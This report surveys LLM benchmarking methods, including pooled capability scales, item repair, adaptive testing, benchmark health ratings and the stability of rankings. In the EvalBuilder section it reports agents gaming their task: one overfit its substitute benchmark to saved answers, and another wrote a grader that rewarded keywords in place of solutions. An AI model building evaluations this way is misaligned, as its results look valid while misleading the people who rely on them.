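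On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fit had an average R² of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. The program had already used those scores, so this shows how well one number summarises a model, not how well the method predicts new results. A separate check used *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. The team fitted the relationship between capability and time horizon on about 60% of the models with known horizons, then predicted the horizons of the rest with an R² of 0.85. The median R² for single benchmarks was 0.62. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but with only about ten models.

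The method uses one average score per benchmark, so, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight without adding any information. Suppose a model's result on one test implies a capability of 1.0, its result on another implies 2.0, and the two curves are equally steep. The fitted capability is then about 1.5, but splitting the second test in two raises it to about 1.67. Likewise, a developer who publishes five variants of a mathematics test gives mathematics five times the weight of a single test. Results for individual questions would solve this, but for many benchmarks they aren't published.

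Item errors also carry over, because the fit counts points lost to impossible tasks as a lack of ability. The fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks too, because it is hard to tell a hard test from an extremely hard one when nearly every model scores close to zero.

A single number also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code. Contamination could also explain part of the SWE-bench result.

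Pooled results can also be used to predict scores on tests that nobody has run. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) covers cases where few models have taken a test and those few answered different questions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts scores on 133 benchmarks and uses disagreement between predictors as one sign that a prediction is unreliable. Prediction could save a lot of computing time. Running BLOOM on the HELM test collection took 4,200 hours of GPU time, according to Guanhua Zhang's slides for Friday Talks (2025). But according to the same slides, methods for predicting benchmark performance fail for models that are better than earlier ones, which are usually the models people most want to test.

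### Repairing items and regrading old answers

Developers can use the flagging methods of Truong and colleagues and of Land and Bikel to decide where to look for bad items. Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong, who worked on the first method, hope to help benchmark organisations correct or remove such items, according to Stanford University (2025).

How much work a repair takes depends on what changes. If the developer corrects a reference answer or drops an item, anyone with the saved responses can recompute every past score. The same applies to a repaired test suite, as when Longtail-SWE ran its new tests on existing patches. If the repair changes the question itself, the models have to answer it again. Developers can therefore best preserve old comparisons by publishing both the responses and a list of changed items.

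Repairing a benchmark cannot undo contamination, and it may not make a saturated benchmark useful again. For example, leading models can still solve the school mathematics problems in a corrected GSM8K.

### Choosing questions for each model

A very easy question reveals little about a strong model, and a very hard one reveals little about a weak model. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, therefore borrow a method from computerised school exams, in which each answer affects the next question. They first use the results of 102 language models to estimate the difficulty *b* and discrimination *a* of every item. The test then repeats four steps:

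1. Estimate the model's ability from its answers so far.
2. For each unused item, calculate *P*, the chance that a model of that ability answers correctly.
3. Ask the item with the most *Fisher information*, which is *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*).
4. Update the estimate, and stop when the question budget runs out.

Suppose the current ability estimate is 0.5. An item with a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2 has *P* = 0.5, so its information is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. An item with the same discrimination but a difficulty of 2.5 has *P* = 0.018, so its information is only 0.07. A third item has the ideal difficulty of 0.5 but a discrimination of only 0.5, so its information is 0.06. The test selects the first item because it has the most information. A correct answer raises the estimate and leads to a harder question.

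Hofmann and colleagues tried this on six models, using six older benchmarks and 61 to 94 training checkpoints per model. They measured validity by comparing a model's rank on one test with its rank on another test of the same ability, such as MMLU and ARC Challenge. They measured variance by how much scores changed between neighbouring checkpoints, relative to the overall gain. Lower values are better for both.

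| Questions per benchmark | Rank distance, random questions | Rank distance, adaptive | Variation, random questions | Variation, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

The paper's main result is that adaptive testing on MMLU had higher validity and lower variance than random sampling with one-fiftieth as many questions. The averages in the table support only a tenfold reduction, because 50 adaptive questions did better than 500 random ones on both measures, but 10 did slightly worse.

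Much of the gain in validity came from the statistical model rather than the adaptive selection. With 100 randomly chosen questions, estimating ability instead of counting correct answers reduced the rank distance from 16.9 to 10.6. TinyBenchmarks, an earlier method that gives every model the same 100 selected questions, reached 9.8, close to the adaptive test's 8.7, but its variation was 30.5, compared with 6.1 for the adaptive test. Adaptive selection is therefore most useful to someone who needs a steady signal, such as a developer tracking a model during training.

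The method also selected fewer mislabelled questions. Random sets of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.75, compared with 0.01 in the adaptive sets, because mislabelled questions often discriminate poorly between strong and weak models. The method would not avoid a mislabelled question if strong models gave the same wrong answer as the answer key.

The method also has trouble with new models. If none of the original 102 models solved an item, the method can only classify it as very hard. A much better model soon reaches a group of such items, which the test cannot rank by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues recommend regular updates with newer results, so the initial saving depends on someone continuing to run full tests on some models.

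### Asking an agent for a cheap substitute

Adaptive testing still uses the original questions, so it helps little when one task takes an agent half a day. *EvalBuilder* tests whether agents can write a quicker substitute. The agent receives the scores and step-by-step records of seven models on the original test, called the *reference benchmark*. It has 16 hours to write about 50 new tasks and a grader that together rank those models in the same order. During that time it can query the seven models, compare its ranking with the benchmark's and revise its work.

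After the agent submits its benchmark, the harness collects new answers from the seven visible models and three held-out ones (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6). The main measure is *pairwise accuracy*, the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order. Ten models form 45 pairs, so 31 matching pairs give 69%. Random ordering would give about 50%. The held-out figures below cover every pair with at least one held-out model.

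| Agent that wrote the substitute | Terminal-Bench 2.1, visible | Terminal-Bench 2.1, held-out | SWE-bench Verified, visible | SWE-bench Verified, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 58% | 55% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67% | 58% | 70% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57% | 33% | 55% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 42% | 55% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62% | 75% | 50% | 68% |

On average, the substitutes ordered 56% of visible pairs and 51% of held-out pairs correctly, so they were hardly better than guessing for new models. The best one overall, which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for Terminal-Bench, got 69% of all pairs right. A random order of ten models would do at least that well about 8% of the time, and this was the best of ten attempts. Some failures may come from the reference rankings. Leading models score so close together on SWE-bench Verified that rerunning it might also change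 their order.

More time would probably not have fixed the main problem, because only one agent used all 16 hours. DeepSeek-V4-Flash built its SWE-bench substitute around nine tasks whose scores happened to match the known ranking, then added 31 on which, by its own account, all the visible models scored the same. This version reached 90% on the saved answers. The final version did too, but its score fell to 55% when the same visible models answered again. One of GPT-5.4's graders relied on keywords and answer length, so it gave high scores to text with the right keywords and an empty function but no solution.

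Even a successful substitute would save money only on later models, because someone must first run the expensive test on the seven visible ones. So far, choosing good questions from an existing test has worked much better than asking an agent to imitate the test's ranking.

### Which tests to keep

A team that wants to reuse benchmarks also has to decide which ones still work. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, rate 158 benchmarks using scores from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. The index gives roughly equal weight to three qualities:

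- **Discrimination:** how many pairs of models differ by more than 2% of the observed score range, and how widely the scores spread.
- **Resistance to saturation:** how much room remains at the top, with some allowance for how fast scores are rising.
- **Impact:** how many models report a result, with more weight for capable models.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, came first with 0.685. SWE-Lancer, a test based on freelance programming jobs, came second with 0.599. GSM8K ranked 140th and HellaSwag 142nd. These results fit common opinion, but a test chosen for its low scores automatically does well on one of the three measures.

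Impact is a questionable reason to keep a benchmark, because it favors tests that developers already report. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, ranked 16th despite scoring only 0.115 out of 1 for resistance to saturation. Almost half of its total score came from impact. Leaving impact out of the ranking moves benchmarks by an average of 11 places and by as many as 66. Popular tests do have more results to pool, so impact matters for a Rosetta Stone scale, but it is weak evidence of whether a benchmark can separate next year's models.

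The ratings also go out of date quickly. Version 6 of LiveCodeBench ranked sixth on data up to April 2026, but LiveCodeBench was saturated by September. The saturation study of 60 benchmarks is more useful to someone comparing only the leading models. Neither study checks whether individual reference answers are correct, so a team should audit a promising benchmark before adopting it.

### How firm a narrow lead is

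Combining and trimming tests changes which questions count, and this may reorder closely ranked models. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for items that favoured one model family over another among models of similar estimated ability. They kept the half of each benchmark with the smallest family differences and weighted those items to preserve the original mix of subjects and difficulty. To avoid circular analysis, they chose the items using models from one group of developers and ranked models from another.

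The overall rankings changed little, with only 2.5% to 4.2% of pairs of models from different families switching places. But among pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other, between 31% and 47% switched on four of the five benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, the new selection reversed 47.1% of these near-ties, while random selections of the same size reversed a median of 18.5%. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, both figures were about 34%.

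The reduced tests are not necessarily better, because some of the differences between model families may reflect real differences in skill. Zheng and Yang don't claim that the tests are better. Their study shows that a lead of less than a point can depend on which reasonable set of questions the developer chose, even on a benchmark with thousands of questions. No model family gained consistently across the five benchmarks, so the results don't support correcting every ranking in one family's favour.

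### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems who published a book on benchmarks in 2026, considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but not beyond repair (Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, 2026). In his essay for the institute, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he concludes that they are mainly good for ranking models, not for measuring how well a model performs. In image recognition, accuracy changed from one dataset to another, but the order of the models mostly stayed the same. The main models kept their ranking when researchers retrained them on ImageNot, a noisy dataset built to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size.

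He argues that language models have weakened this stability because they have had different amounts of practice on the tested task. He proposes fine-tuning every model on the same practice data before the test. This makes the comparison fairer, but outsiders often cannot retrain a closed model. It also measures how a model performs after equal practice, while a customer wants to know how it performs as sold.

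Another difficulty with pooling tests is that, when models are ordered by average rank, adding weaker models can change which one leads. Zhang and Hardt, in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare tasks to voters and models to candidates. Suppose Model A beats Model B on two tasks and loses on a third, so A has the better average rank. Now add two weaker models that finish last on the first two tasks but land between B and A on the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, B's are 2, 2 and 1, and B takes the lead although neither model's answers have changed. Zhang and Hardt find that the more diverse the tasks are, the more sensitive a ranking is to such irrelevant changes. The Rosetta Stone method avoids this problem because it uses scores instead of ranks, but new models can still shift its estimates of benchmark difficulty.

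The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes two results from Hardt's group that bear on whether to repair old tests or build new ones. The first is that a benchmark meant for ranking should use one label per item when annotators are unreliable, which implies spending money on more items instead of double-checking labels. This is reassuring if the mistakes are random, but less so for a generated benchmark, where the designer model's mistakes can favour related models. The group also proved that progress can stall after a few rounds when developers keep collecting items that defeat the current models. That result applies to loops such as ArenaBencher's, not to live benchmarks that only add recent problems.

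Rankings are also not enough for some decisions. Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready for use. A hospital choosing a diagnostic model needs to know how often each model is wrong, which a ranking doesn't measure.

### Building or consolidating

The two approaches tend to fail in different places:

| | Building a new benchmark | Consolidating existing ones |
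|---|---|---|
| Cost | From under a cent to a few dollars per item in model calls, plus review and new runs of every model | Almost nothing to pool published scores; adaptive testing needs item-level results from many models |
| Comparability over time | Lost unless older models run again or editions share items | Good, if enough models link the tests |
| Contamination | New items block old answers but not familiar formats | Past exposure remains |
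| Item errors | Each edition brings new ones | Known errors can be corrected, but unknown ones remain |
| New abilities | Can cover them | Limited to what earlier developers tested |
| Room at the top | Can add harder items | Limited by the hardest sound items |

Consolidation works best for measuring trends. A new benchmark can show how much models improved between 2023 and 2026 only if someone runs the old models on it, and providers may have withdrawn them. Pooled scores already cover that period. Years of use have also exposed many errors in older tests, whereas a new pipeline's mistakes are still unknown. Consolidation is the better choice when existing tests cover the ability, the models score in the middle of the scale, and the developers have published enough results to link or repair the tests.

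A new benchmark is worth building when the ability is new, the leading models have reached the top of the scale, or contamination could change the decision, provided that someone can check the items. If every leading model scores 95% on an existing test, better statistics can extract a little more information from the scores, but they can't show how the models handle harder work. Pooling can't measure a skill that nobody has tested. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that developers have a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than of how to create meaningful tests at the frontier.

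Approaches that combine existing benchmarks with new items can keep some of the advantages of both. BenchHarness turns old datasets into new items, but it inherits their errors. Zheng and Yang cite work by Habba and others that keeps the measured properties of shared items fixed as a collection grows, so that new items are placed on the existing scale.

### A worked decision

Suppose a company maintains a Kotlin app and must choose between two coding agents. On a public Python benchmark of 500 tasks, the agents score 78% and 76%. The team starts with the easiest step, which is to download the saved results, remove 50 tasks that auditors found broken and recompute the scores. The gap is still two points, and the margin of error is about four points if the agents' results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5. A different selection of tasks could easily reverse the ranking.

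More work on the Python results would not help much, because the company needs to know about Kotlin. Longtail-SWE includes Kotlin, but its 202 tasks cover 13 languages, about 16 each on average. If the agents solve around 60% of these tasks, the margin of error for a set of 16 is about 24 percentage points.

The team therefore builds its own test from private code changes that its developers merged after both agents were released. One agent costs more, and the company would pay for it only if it solved at least ten percentage points more tasks. The team needs about 190 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size, before allowing for variation between runs. Von Arx and colleagues estimate that checking a generated scenario takes 15 minutes. At that rate, reviewing the 190 tasks would take about 48 hours. If each task turns out to need an hour of review, the team could settle for detecting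 a 15-point gap, which takes about 84 tasks.

The company keeps the repaired Python benchmark to track how agents improve from year to year. If its app had been in Python and the agents had been ten points apart, the company could have chosen between them using the public results alone.
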